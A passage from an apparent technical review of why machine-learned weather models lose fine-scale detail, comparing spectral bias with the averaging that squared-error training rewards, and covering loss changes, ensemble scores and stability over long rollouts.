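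The combination had almost no spectral bias, but only when the method gave the neural operator's prediction less weight at the frequencies where it is less accurate. Equal weight at all frequencies reduced the error at individual points but left nearly all of the bias. This remedy replaces the operator's poor fine-scale estimates with information the operator was never given, and doesn't speed up any slow direction in the operator itself. It is therefore available only where someone has measured part of the answer.

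## The rival explanation: squared error rewards averaging over unpredictable detail

In weather forecasting, the input does not fully determine the output. The remedies for neural operators rely on it doing so, because only then is any missing detail something the network failed to learn. Many different maps for five days from now are consistent with what forecasters know of today's weather, and they differ most in their small features. A network trained on squared error does best by returning the average of those maps, which is smoother than any of them. This is true for every architecture and optimiser, even one with no preference for smooth functions, so it is the main challenge to the premise that no cause other than implicit regularisation is enough to produce the blur.

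### A storm in an uncertain place

The earlier toy storm was a single grid point with a wind of 100 and calm air on both sides. Suppose its strength is certain but its position is not. It has a 50% chance of being at the expected point, a 25% chance of being one point to the left, and a 25% chance of being one point to the right.

| Forecast | Winds at the three points | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
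| Sharp storm at the likeliest point | 0, 100, 0 | 10,000 |
| No storm | 0, 0, 0 | 10,000 |
| Average of the possible outcomes | 25, 50, 25 | 6,250 |

The sharp forecast is exactly right half the time. When it is wrong, it is wrong at two points, because it predicts a storm where there is none and calm air where the storm is. Each error adds 100² to the total. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and here it makes a good storm forecast score no better on average than a forecast of calm.

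The best forecast, 25, 50, 25, is the same as the neighbour filter's output for the storm. Averaging over the storm's possible positions applies a low-pass filter whose weights are the probabilities of those positions.

The general rule takes one line. If an uncertain quantity y has mean m, a forecast a has the expected squared error

E(y − a)² = variance of y + (m − a)²

The variance does not depend on the forecast, so the best choice at every grid point is a = m, the conditional mean, which is the average of all outcomes consistent with the input. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* that, at each wavenumber, the conditional mean lacks exactly as much energy as the starting state leaves undetermined. In the toy example, the true storm has an energy of 100² = 10,000 and the average map has 3,750. The missing 6,250 is the variance that no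 forecast can remove.

### The best height for a partly predictable wave

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much damping is best. Let the true height of a wave vary from day to day with a typical size of 1. Let the forecast height have a typical size of σ and a correlation of ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

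σ² + 1 − 2σρ

For a fixed ρ, the squared error is smallest at σ = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². A forecast with the full, realistic height (σ = 1) has an error of 2 − 2ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Error at the full height | Error at height ρ | Energy left at height ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 81% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, damping the predicted wave to 60 per cent of its height lowers the squared error from 0.80 to 0.64. Below a correlation of 0.5, predicting a wave of realistic height gives a larger error than predicting no wave.

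The same calculation works for a whole map. Subich and colleagues split the map into spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, so that the squared error separates by wavenumber. Coherence takes the place of ρ, so the best ratio of forecast to true amplitude at each wavenumber equals the coherence there.

Coherence generally falls with wavenumber because the same position error is a larger fraction of a shorter wave. If a forecast has the right pattern but misplaces it by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 100 km, the coherence is 0.99 for a wave 4,000 km long, 0.82 for 1,000 km, 0.45 for 500 km and 0.04 for 250 km. Squared error then favours a forecast that keeps nearly all of the 4,000 km wave's amplitude and very little of the 250 km wave's.

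Garg and colleagues give the squared error from shifting a wave of amplitude A by a phase angle φ as A²(1 − cos φ). Leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2, which is smaller once the shift exceeds 60 degrees, or a sixth of a wavelength. For a 500 km wave, that is about 83 km. Garg and colleagues put the threshold at about half a wavelength, but their formula gives a sixth.

### Changing the loss in GraphCast

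If squared error causes the blur, the same network should produce sharp forecasts under a different loss. Subich and colleagues tried this with GraphCast, a learned weather model that Google DeepMind released in 2023. They first rewrote the squared error. If a is the forecast's amplitude at some wavenumber, b the true amplitude and c the coherence, the squared error at that wavenumber is

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

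The first term measures the error in amplitude. The second measures waves in the wrong place, and it shrinks when a shrinks, which is why damping pays. Their adjusted loss replaces the product ab with the larger of the two squares:

(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − c)

As long as the forecast is weaker than the truth, max(a², b²) equals b², so damping no longer reduces the second term. With b = 1 and c = 0.6, the loss is 0.96 for a damped forecast with a = 0.6 and 0.80 for an undamped one with a = 1, so the undamped forecast now scores better. The adjusted loss has no tunable constants, and like squared error it is zero only when forecast and truth are identical.

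Subich and colleagues started from GraphCast's published weights and trained the model further on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2021, first on single six-hour steps and then on rollouts of up to 12 steps. They tested it on 2022. The extra training took about 26 days on one GPU, compared with roughly a year to train a comparable model from scratch.

They defined effective resolution as the wavelength at which a forecast has lost a quarter of its energy. For five-day forecasts from the original GraphCast, this was about 1,250 km on a 28 km grid. The retrained model never lost fine detail in this way. In long forecasts it had slightly too much energy at wavelengths shorter than about 160 km, so they took that as its effective resolution. The first figure measures blur and the second measures noise, so their ratio of about eight is only a rough measure of the improvement.

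More training alone did not sharpen the forecasts, which stayed blurred when Subich and colleagues repeated the schedule with ordinary squared error. Training with mean absolute error made them moderately sharper at wavelengths between 250 and 1,250 km, but they were still too smooth. Absolute error favours the median of the possible outcomes, which also tends to be smooth when positions are uncertain.

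Retraining with the new loss also corrected the fault seen in the forecasts of Hurricane Dora. For tropical cyclones between June and September 2022, the original GraphCast's winds were too weak, and the bias grew with lead time. The retrained model's storms were about as strong as those in the analyses it was trained on, which are slightly weaker than real storms. Its errors in storm position were the same as the original's.

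A model could match the true spectrum by adding the same meaningless noise to every forecast. To check for this, Subich and colleagues grouped nine forecasts for the same time, started at 12-hour intervals. The retrained model's groups had a more realistic spread and better probabilistic scores for most variables, while the error of the group average changed little. Precipitation scores were worse at short lead times. Precipitation is never negative and often falls in small patches, so waves describe it poorly.

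This experiment proves that GraphCast's architecture can produce sharp maps and that gradient-based training can get it to do so. It doesn't quite prove that squared error caused the original blur, because a loss that strongly rewards the right energy might also overcome a bias towards smoothness that comes from training. Better evidence that squared error was the cause comes from a coarser version of GraphCast trained on it. During training, the model's amplitude at a wavelength of 400 km closely followed its coherence, as the derivation predicts.

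Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, repeated the intervention on another network, a global model from the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute with a grid spacing of about 1 degree. Fine-tuning on a version of the adjusted loss restored most of the missing energy between wavenumbers 10 and 100. The typical error rose by a few per cent, as expected when a model stops damping unpredictable detail.

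They also found a form of the damping specific to wind. Weather models usually represent wind by its eastward and northward components, and a forecast that gets the direction wrong can lower its squared error by reducing the speed. If the direction is off by 30 degrees, the speed that minimises squared error is cos 30°, or 87 per cent, of the true speed. When Dunstan and colleagues scored speed and direction separately in the loss, the bias towards slow winds shrank, though the strongest winds were still too weak.

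### Training on many possible outcomes

A model trained with the adjusted loss still produces one forecast. Other models produce an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from the same starting map, each meant to be one possible outcome. Training them requires a loss that does not favour the average.

One such loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For two forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, a common version is

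½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

where lower is better. The first part is the average distance from the truth, and the second part subtracts half the distance between the two forecasts. Suppose a wave's height is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If both forecasts are 0, the score is 1. If each is 1 or −1 at random, the average distance from the truth is still 1, but the two forecasts differ by 2 half the time, so the score averages 0.5. Random, realistic forecasts therefore beat the blurred one. Squared error ranks them the other way, with an average of 2 for a random forecast and 1 for zero.

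Diffusion models produce sharp outputs in a different way. Each run starts from pure noise, removes it in steps, and ends in one sample from the possible outcomes. Many of these models use squared error to train the noise-removal steps, so squared error produces blur only when a model has to predict the whole outcome at once.

Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues (2026), in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, trained a network called Mosaic on the CRPS. They ran 48 forecasts of Hurricane Ian from each of several starting dates. The individual forecasts had distinct wind fields, and their average was smoother, especially at long lead times. Averaging the ensemble brings back the blur that a network trained on squared error produces directly.

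One drawback of sharp samples is that each has a larger error than the average would. The CRPS is also usually calculated separately at each grid point, so it does not directly measure whether neighbouring winds fit together. Garg and colleagues found unrealistic patterns of converging and diverging winds in AIFS-ENS, the ensemble version of ECMWF's learned model, and suggest that the noise used to create its spread is responsible. Atlas, a diffusion model from Nvidia, had realistic or excessive energy at fine scales, but the physical balance between its winds and pressures had clearly degraded by day 15.

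### Ten weather models compared

Garg and colleagues ran ten learned weather models from 30 starting dates and compared their spectra with those of ERA5. Seven were trained on squared error: two graph networks, four transformers and the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO). The other three were AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, both trained on the CRPS, and Atlas.

At day 1, nearly all the spectra were close to the truth up to a wavenumber of about 150. Pangu-Weather was a partial exception at finer scales. By day 5, all seven models trained on squared error had too little energy at high wavenumbers, and their energy ratio fell below one-half near wavenumber 80, a wavelength of about 500 km. By day 15 the deficit had reached wavenumber 30, or about 1,300 km. None of the three probabilistic models had such a deficit.

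Garg and colleagues infer that the loss causes the deficit, because the seven networks have little else in common. But they caution that each model has its own combination of data, loss and training schedule, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The closest thing to a controlled pair is AIFS and AIFS-ENS, which share a type of network, a size, the training data and a schedule of increasingly long rollouts. Garg and colleagues measure how far each model's spectrum departs from the truth at wavenumbers up to 200. For day 5 winds about 5 km up, their index corresponds to a typical energy discrepancy of a factor of 6.5 for AIFS and 1.3 for AIFS-ENS.

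Architecture still matters at small scales. Above wavenumber 50, models from the same family had more similar errors than models from different families. The errors were most alike among the two graph networks and the ensemble model related to them.

### Faults that add energy at fine scales

Changing the loss does not remove some fine-scale errors, and these tend to add energy. FastNet's spectrum has an unphysical rise near wavenumber 100 that grows with lead time, and the adjusted loss did not reduce it. That wavenumber corresponds to about 2 degrees, the spacing of the internal mesh on which the network does most of its processing. In forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which hit northwestern Europe in November 2023, winds calculated from the pressure field had a honeycomb pattern that matched the positions of the mesh points.

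Dunstan and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the source, but a different change of loss removed most of the pattern. They added the horizontal slopes of each field to the squared error, as the H¹ loss for neural operators does, and trained with this loss from the start. The rise disappeared for most variables, but the overall error was larger. When they added the slopes only in fine-tuning, the error rose quickly and the pattern shrank much more slowly. The architecture can therefore create an artefact, and the choice of loss can determine whether it remains after training.

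Zhdanov and colleagues describe two other faults of this kind, aliasing and leakage. Aliasing occurs when a network computes on a grid too coarse to represent the waves it creates. For example, if a nonlinear function squares a wave with 3 cycles, the result contains a wave with 6 cycles. On a grid of 8 points, which can hold at most 4 cycles, that wave takes the same values as one with 2 cycles. This false pattern can then reappear as fine detail when the network returns to the full grid.

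Leakage occurs in models that predict the change since the last map and add it to that map. Fine-scale errors in the old map carry over, and errors in the predicted change add to them at every step.

They compared the energy of ten-metre wind at the finest scale, as a fraction of the truth, in one-day forecasts.

| Model | Energy at the highest wavenumber |
|---|---|
| Stormer (single forecast) | 0.24 |
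| ArchesWeather-Mx4 (single forecast) | 0.47 |
| Mosaic | 0.97 |
| Mosaic with a coarser internal grid | 1.02 |
| Mosaic predicting the change | 1.00 |

Both altered versions of Mosaic have ratios close to 1, so the ratio alone would not reveal a fault. Zhdanov and colleagues infer one because both spectra turn upward at the finest scales. In a separate, smaller training run, the coarser grid also raised the average error of six-hour forecasts by 3.9 per cent. The evidence for aliasing is therefore stronger than the evidence for leakage, but both effects are small compared with the energy lost by the two models that make a single forecast.

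Those two models differ from Mosaic in architecture as well as loss. Zhdanov and colleagues trained one network with CRPS and again with squared error. The CRPS version's error was about 1 per cent lower, but this comparison did not include spectra.

### Networks learn to damp before they learn to predict

Coherence can be low because the atmosphere does not determine the detail or because the network has not learned it yet. The derivation treats both cases alike, since the amplitude that minimises squared error equals the coherence, whatever limits it. Squared error can therefore blur detail that is predictable but that the network has not learned yet.

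Subich and colleagues saw this in the coarse, 1-degree version of GraphCast. They tracked the 400 km component of temperature at about 1.5 km altitude in six-hour forecasts. After a brief adjustment from the random start, the network damped this component heavily, then gradually restored some of its amplitude as coherence rose. They conclude that such models learn to smooth fine scales faster than they learn to predict them. The atmosphere did not become more predictable during training, so the early damping at this scale must be partly due to what the network had not yet learned.

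Spectral bias may therefore contribute to blur even in a model whose blur follows the formula for squared error. If the network learns fine detail slowly, coherence stays low for longer, and the loss keeps the amplitude low until coherence rises. But the observation does not show why the learning is slow, because the theorems on learning speed concern input frequency, not wavenumber.

Subich and colleagues used the adjusted loss only to fine-tune a trained model. They speculate that the damping might help early in training, where it "might act as an implicit regularization" that smooths the model's gradients and speeds up learning. This use of the term is looser than usual, because the damping comes from the loss.

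### Tests that separate the explanations

The most direct test uses fine detail that the input fully determines, so there is nothing to average over and the conditional mean is the exact answer. In *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025) adapted the experiment in which Rahaman and colleagues fitted a sum of ten sine waves. After 60,000 training steps on squared error, the network had a mean squared error of 0.202 and still fitted the fast waves poorly.

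They then added a second term to the loss. It sorts the waves of the output into bins by wavenumber and computes the average over bins of

(1 − forecast energy in the bin / true energy in the bin)²

In the new loss term, a bin with little energy counts as much as a bin with a lot. Each wave in the one-dimensional test has its own bin. With the best weight on the new term, the mean squared error fell to 0.018, but the smallest weight tested gave no improvement. Nothing in this test was unpredictable, so the original blur came from slow learning. However, the network stores a curve as a function of position, so the result may not carry over to a weather model.

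Checking whether a sharper loss reduces the error as well as correcting the spectrum also helps to separate the two explanations. In the sine-wave test the error fell by more than 90%, so the loss recovered real detail that the network had not learned. In GraphCast the storms became stronger but their positions were no more accurate. Chakraborty and colleagues found the same in simulations of two-dimensional turbulence, where the binned term brought the energy spectrum close to the truth without significantly improving the correlation with the true flow. The binned term compares only energy, so a model can satisfy it with realistic eddies in the wrong places. One would expect this pattern if the missing detail was mostly unpredictable.

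Averaging predicts that the deficit grows with lead time, because coherence falls as the forecast gets longer. A network that applied the same slight low-pass filter at every step would also lose more detail the longer it ran, so the growth alone is weak evidence for averaging. The shape of the growth is more informative. The table gives the typical factor by which the forecast's energy differs from the truth, calculated from the spectral index of Garg and colleagues for winds about 5 km up.

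| Model | Training loss | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFNO | squared error | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| GraphCast | squared error | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| AIFS | squared error | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Most of the discrepancy in the winds was present by day 3. It then grew slowly in GraphCast and AIFS, and not at all in SFNO. The index treats excess and missing energy alike, so it can hide changes that offset each other. Even so, SFNO does not show the steadily growing deficit that the conditional mean would have. This is probably because SFNO was trained only on single steps, while GraphCast and AIFS were trained on rollouts. The theorem describes the best forecast for the lead time in the loss, so training only on single steps does not train a model to return the average of all the states possible after fifteen days.

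A cleaner test keeps the same network and changes only the lead time in the loss. When Subich and colleagues trained the coarse GraphCast on rollouts that grew from one step to 12, its forecasts became smoother at the longer lead times, which fits the averaging explanation.

The two explanations differ most at the first step. Six hours ahead, most of the weather is still predictable, so averaging should cause little blur except at the finest scales. Yet the original GraphCast already damped fine scales significantly after one step. Some of this may be real unpredictability, since small thunderstorms can form and die within six hours. The rest would be detail that the network could have learned but did not. A physics-based forecast from the same starting map could help measure that part. Wherever its coherence with the truth is higher than the network's, the detail was predictable, and squared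 error did not reward averaging it away.

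## Stability against detail in models that run on their own output

Most global learned weather models predict six hours ahead. To simulate 60 days, such a model runs 240 times, and each run after the first takes the previous output as input, so errors in fine detail are fed back into the model. Fronts and storm cores may disappear if the model damps fine detail slightly at each step, while letting fine detail grow may eventually produce impossible winds, as happened with the first version of FourCastNet near Typhoon Mawar. Stability over repeated steps is different from the stability of the minima found in training.

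### How small-scale errors reach large scales

Fine and broad patterns in a fluid don't evolve separately. The wind carries its own variations along, so the equations of motion multiply the flow by its own slope, and multiplying two waves produces waves of other lengths:

sin 50x · sin 52x = ½ cos 2x − ½ cos 102x

When two fine waves with 50 and 52 cycles around the globe interact, they feed a wave with only 2 cycles and another with 102. If a model makes the 52-cycle wave 10 per cent too strong, this contribution to the 2-cycle wave is also 10 per cent too strong. A network that has learned the physics well reproduces this exchange, and so spreads its fine-scale errors to the scale of continents.

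*Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* (Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh, 2023) describes how a model can fail when its fine scales have the wrong amount of energy. If they have too little, the model behaves as if the air were too viscous, and it stays bounded but drifts towards an unrealistic climate. If they have too much, the excess grows until the simulation blows up. The paper's smallest example is a two-layer quasi-geostrophic model, a simplified simulation of the mid-latitude jet stream. A network trained on the simulation's output made errors in the fine scales of the lower layer, which led to far too much heat transport towards the pole and then to unrealistic winds.

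### One wave over 240 steps

The arithmetic of a long rollout is easiest to see with a single wave. Suppose the model multiplies any error in the wave's height by a factor a at each step and also adds a fresh error of size ε. After n steps, the fresh errors have accumulated to

ε (aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

| Factor per step | An initial error of 1 after 240 steps | Accumulated fresh errors after 240 steps |
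|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 116 | 5,700 ε |
| 1.00 | 1 | 240 ε |
| 0.98 | 0.008 | 50 ε |

A factor of 0.98 keeps the errors small, but in a linear model it also shrinks the wave, to 45 per cent of its original height after ten days and 0.8 per cent after 60.

Real weather retains some fine detail because the large scales keep adding to the small ones. If each step multiplies a wave's height by a and then adds a fixed height F, the height settles at F/(1 − a), which is 50F when a is 0.98 and 100F when a is 0.99. So if a model damps the wave by 2 per cent per step and nature damps it by 1 per cent, the model's wave settles at half the true height. This levelling off may be why SFNO's spectral discrepancy was as large on day 3 as on day 15 in the comparison by Garg and colleagues.

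A factor above 1 can be correct. Weather is chaotic, so two nearly identical states drift apart, and an accurate model has to amplify some errors. This growth stops once the two simulations differ as much as the weather on two unrelated days, whereas in a blow-up it continues without limit.

### Smoothing as numerical diffusion

Conventional simulators have the same difficulty. In the atmosphere, energy passes from large eddies to smaller ones until friction removes it at scales of millimetres. A grid with a spacing of 28 km cannot represent the smallest eddies, so energy builds up in the shortest waves the grid can hold. Modellers therefore add artificial diffusion, which damps short waves. The simplest version moves each grid value towards the average of its neighbours, and at a suitable strength it is the neighbour filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼.

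That filter is too blunt to apply at every step. Many simulators use a higher-order version, which compares each value uᵢ with two neighbours on either side:

uᵢ − (1/16)(uᵢ₋₂ − 4uᵢ₋₁ + 6uᵢ − 4uᵢ₊₁ + uᵢ₊₂)

Both filters remove a wave that repeats every 2 grid points in a single step, but they treat longer waves very differently.

| Wavelength in grid points | Height left after 240 neighbour filters | Height left after 240 higher-order filters |
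|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 87% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |

Smoothing helps when it removes energy from waves too short for the grid to handle about as fast as it arrives, but does harm when it also damps the waves that make up the weather. A modeller sets the cut-off of a conventional diffusion term directly, but in a learned model it results from the loss, the architecture and the training together. After five days, the original GraphCast had lost a quarter of its energy at a scale of 1,250 km, or about 45 grid lengths, which is much more smoothing than the grid requires.

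### Spectral bias as the universal cause

Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that spectral bias is the cause of instability for any deep-learning architecture and any turbulent flow. They use the term for any failure to match the true spectrum at high wavenumbers, whether the model has too little energy there or too much.

Part of their evidence comes from existing weather models. FourCastNet, GraphCast and a version of Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps all blew up in long rollouts. Pangu-Weather with steps of 6 or 24 hours and FourCastNetv2, an SFNO, stayed bounded, but their ten-year averages were wrong. Pangu-Weather had strong mean winds high above the equator, where the real average is close to zero, and FourCastNetv2 had unphysical variations near the poles. The spectra of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNetv2 already differed from ERA5's after a single step.

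They then trained a U-Net, a small convolutional network with about 100,000 weights, on coarse weather data and on the quasi-geostrophic flow. In both cases it predicted the first days accurately but produced unphysical values after about 100 days. Weather models can accumulate errors at the poles, where the grid lines crowd together, but this cannot explain the failure on the quasi-geostrophic flow, which has no poles.

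In these runs, spectral errors come before instability. The runs don't show that the errors determine whether a model becomes unstable, because the models that stayed bounded had them too. The mathematical argument is limited in a different way, because it concerns input frequency rather than the wavenumber of a map. It shows that the gradient shrinks exponentially with input frequency in a network with one number as input and a tanh activation.

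### A remedy in three parts

The remedy that Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose, called FouRKS, has three parts.

- A spectral regulariser adds a term to the loss that compares the sizes of the predicted and true Fourier components above a chosen wavenumber.
- A fourth-order Runge–Kutta integrator makes the network predict a rate of change, evaluates it four times within each step and combines the results.
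- A spectrum correction runs during the rollout. Every two simulated days, it adjusts the last two layers so that the fine-scale spectrum matches the average of the training data. A second network, which estimates the fine scales from the large ones, gets the same correction.

They tested the parts separately on the quasi-geostrophic flow. With the integrator alone, the error grew more slowly for about 30 days but was large by day 60. With the regulariser alone, the spectrum after one step was correct even at the smallest scales, but the error grew faster than in the plain U-Net. With both, the rollout held up for about 30 days and failed by about day 60. The rollout stayed realistic only when the correction was added, and it ran for 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, with the correct average winds and variability. On coarse weather data with three variables, the corrected model ran for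 ten years.

The causal claim is weaker because the regulariser failed on its own. It repaired the one-step spectrum, which the theory identifies as the source of the problem, but the simulation got worse. The correction works, but it restores the spectrum regardless of what made it drift, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also concede that GraphCast, one of the best-known models, may be an exception. Its spectral error appears to stay constant during the rollout, and they suggest that its blow-up may have some other, unexplored mechanism. If so, the cause they propose can't be universal, though it could still be common.

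### Eight weather models over two years

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, examined the question in a larger set of models. They ran eight models for two simulated years, or 2,920 six-hour steps, and looked for three kinds of failure in up to nine variables.

A variable blows up when its global maximum or minimum grows exponentially over 30 days and leaves the historical range. It loses the seasons when it differs from the normal state for the date by more than ERA5 data shifted by 30 days does. Lehmann and colleagues also count a variable as failing when it has too much small-scale energy, meaning that its average Fourier amplitude at wavelengths below 400 km stays above the largest ERA5 value from 1990 to 2019 for more than 30 days.

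The table gives the number of variables that failed, out of those that each model predicts.

| Model | Blow-up | Too much small-scale energy | Loss of seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| SFNO | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| DLESyM | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| AIFS | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| GraphCast | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
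| FuXi | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| FourCastNet | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

FourCastNet blew up within 12 days, and GraphCast after 10 to 15 months. DLESyM is a climate model with a grid spacing of about 1 degree, while the other seven models use roughly a quarter of a degree.

The benchmark partly supports the mechanism that Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe. In GraphCast and AIFS, the excess energy appeared first at wavelengths below 400 km and then spread to longer ones. GraphCast's mid-level pressure pattern exceeded the energy threshold after 10 days and blew up after 326. But SFNO and DLESyM each exceeded the threshold in one variable, where the excess stayed at small scales and did no visible damage.

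A model can pass the energy test without being sharp, since a blank map would pass too. Pangu-Weather never had excess energy, but it settled into a global state that hardly changed with time, probably because it receives no information about the date. Ten-year rollouts of Aurora and DLESyM underestimated the temperature of hot extremes. The test can also miss faults in small areas. Lehmann and colleagues found that after 250 days GraphCast's surface winds had visible artefacts that hardly affected the global spectrum.

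A model that blurs fine detail early in a run can still build up too much of it later. By day 5, GraphCast and AIFS had too little energy at fine scales, as expected from training on squared error, but both later had too much. A network learns to damp detail on the kind of maps it sees in training. After weeks of running on its own output, it receives maps unlike those and may respond to them differently.

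The two AIFS models show the strongest sign of a trade-off between stability and detail. The ensemble version had a much more realistic spectrum at day 5 than the version trained on squared error, but it failed sooner in long rollouts. Its surface temperature blew up after 26 days, compared with 268 for the squared-error version, and its mid-level pressure pattern after 6 days, compared with 21. For three variables, the ensemble version's small-scale energy was above the threshold from the first day.

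### Removing noise without removing weather

Lehmann and colleagues also added random noise as large as each variable's normal variation to the starting map, and compared the rollout with one started without noise. The difference settled at a constant level in Aurora, SFNO and Pangu-Weather but grew exponentially in GraphCast. During the first days, the difference usually shrank as the models removed some of the noise, then rose as the two simulations drifted into different weather.

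Aurora removed the noise and went on to simulate realistic, changing weather. When the starting map was a picture of a cat, Aurora turned it into plausible weather within about 50 steps. Pangu-Weather also reduced the noise but ended with unrealistic maps. A linear filter can't do what Aurora does, because it treats false and real waves of the same length alike. A network can use the rest of the map to distinguish them.

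Smaller versions of Aurora and SFNO were trained many times to find out which design choices affect stability. Most changes to the attention mechanism, normalisation or number of vertical levels left the rollouts stable. But when the small Aurora was changed to predict the difference from the current map instead of the next map itself, it blew up 72 days into a rollout. The same change improved SFNO, which already has a direct connection from input to output.

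Researchers have attributed SFNO's stability to smoothing by its coarse internal grid, which discards the shortest waves. Lehmann and colleagues doubled the grid's resolution in each direction, to match the data, and the model still didn't blow up. The quarter-degree versions of the small Aurora gradually built up more fine-scale energy than ERA5 has, but also remained bounded. The team also saved the baseline models at several stages of training. None of these versions blew up, though some reproduced the seasons more accurately than others. If the slow learning of fine detail decided stability, one would expect stability to change during training.

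### Injected error and amplified error

A later paper separates the two numbers in the one-wave example, the factor a and the fresh error ε. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, with Chattopadhyay again among them, trained 29 networks to simulate the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaos in one dimension:

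∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x − ∂²u/∂x² − ∂⁴u/∂x⁴

The last two terms make a wave of wavenumber k grow at the rate k² − k⁴. A wave with k = 0.7 grows at a rate of 0.25, and one with k = 2 decays at a rate of 12. The first term carries energy from the growing waves to the decaying ones. The fourth derivative damps short waves as the higher-order filter does, but it is part of the true equation.

For a real network, the factor a becomes a matrix J, which lists how each value of the next state responds to each value of the current one. If e is the accumulated error, one step turns it into

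ε + J e

The largest eigenvalue of J is the factor by which the fastest-growing error grows at each step. Ainslie and colleagues calculated it from the trained network without running a rollout. Two of the 29 networks predicted the next state directly, and their largest eigenvalues were 1.049 and 1.062. The others predicted a rate of change and multiplied it by the time step, so J was the identity matrix plus a small correction. For the 24 of these with ordinary explicit integrators, the largest eigenvalue was at most 1.00034. Over 100 steps, the growth factors are 123 and 410 for the two direct networks and at most about 1.03 for these 24. Early in the rollout, the errors grew in proportion to the number of steps, as the theory predicts for a factor close to 1.

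A model with a smaller spectral error isn't necessarily more stable. After 100 steps, a Fourier neural operator that predicted the next state directly had less excess energy at high wavenumbers than a dense network that integrated a rate of change. Yet after only ten steps, its total error was 26 times the dense network's. New errors at each step also matter in the long run, and several of the dense networks eventually drifted away even though their eigenvalues were close to 1.

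At the finest scale, the exact equation reduces a wave to practically nothing in one time step. The trained networks leave it almost unchanged, because the rate of change they have learned is too smooth to reproduce such fast decay. This smoothness keeps the integration stable. In the simplest integrator, the exact decay rate would multiply the finest wave by about −1,070 per step, and the simulation would fail at once. But the smoothness also leaves in place fine-scale noise that the true equation would remove. This produces a flat error floor, as in the string models, with far too much energy at high wavenumbers.

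Ainslie and colleagues tried two additions to the loss. The first, a spectral regulariser, penalises errors in the Fourier transform of the rate of change. In one matched pair of Fourier neural operators, it cut the error after ten steps to about a fifth. The largest eigenvalue was almost the same, so the regulariser worked by reducing the fresh errors. Much of the excess at high wavenumbers remained. The second addition penalises the error after multiplication by J, so that training also accounts for how much the next step would amplify it. This slowed error growth by a few per cent, and some dense networks still drifted.

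The advantage of predicting a rate of change doesn't carry over directly to weather models. Ainslie and colleagues mostly used a time step of 0.001, over which so little changes that a network can be nearly right by copying its input. Weather changes much more over a six-hour step. Predicting only the change also makes the leakage that Zhdanov and colleagues describe more likely, whereas a network that predicts the whole map can leave out noise in its input. This probably explains why the small Aurora was stable only when it predicted the full map.

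### Realistic spectra after 60 days

FourCastNet 3 also predicts the full map. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (*FourCastNet 3*, 2025) report that this was better than predicting the change at preventing fine-scale artefacts from building up. The network makes ensemble forecasts, and its convolutions are defined on the sphere, so the poles need no special treatment.

Its loss includes the CRPS at each grid point. Shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble separately at every point would turn each map into nonsense but leave this score unchanged. Bonev and colleagues therefore add a CRPS term that compares the ensemble with the truth wave by wave, at all wavelengths. Training began with single steps and continued with four-step rollouts.

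After 15 days, the energy at each wavenumber, averaged over forecasts that started throughout 2020, was within 20 per cent of ERA5. A 20 per cent difference that built up evenly over the 60 steps would be less than 0.4 per cent per step. A forecast of Storm Dennis still had a realistic spectrum after 30 days, and Bonev and colleagues report the same for lead times of up to 60 days, which is 240 steps, as many as in the one-wave example.

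Bonev and colleagues contrast FourCastNet 3's clean spectrum with those of GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, and the ensemble version of AIFS, both of which build up noise at small scales. In conventional simulators, this can be the first sign of a blow-up. The AIFS ensemble did blow up early in the benchmark by Lehmann and colleagues, but the build-up did not always come first. Its surface temperature blew up without ever exceeding the energy threshold, and its mid-level pressure pattern blew up about two weeks before exceeding it. FourCastNet 3 was not among the eight models in that benchmark, and its 60-day test is far shorter than the benchmark's two years. But GraphCast and FuXi had excess energy in several variables within a month, so a clean spectrum at 30 days is a meaningful result. Bonev and colleagues attribute it to the architecture and the loss together, without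 separating their effects.

### Diffusion emulators and the noise schedule

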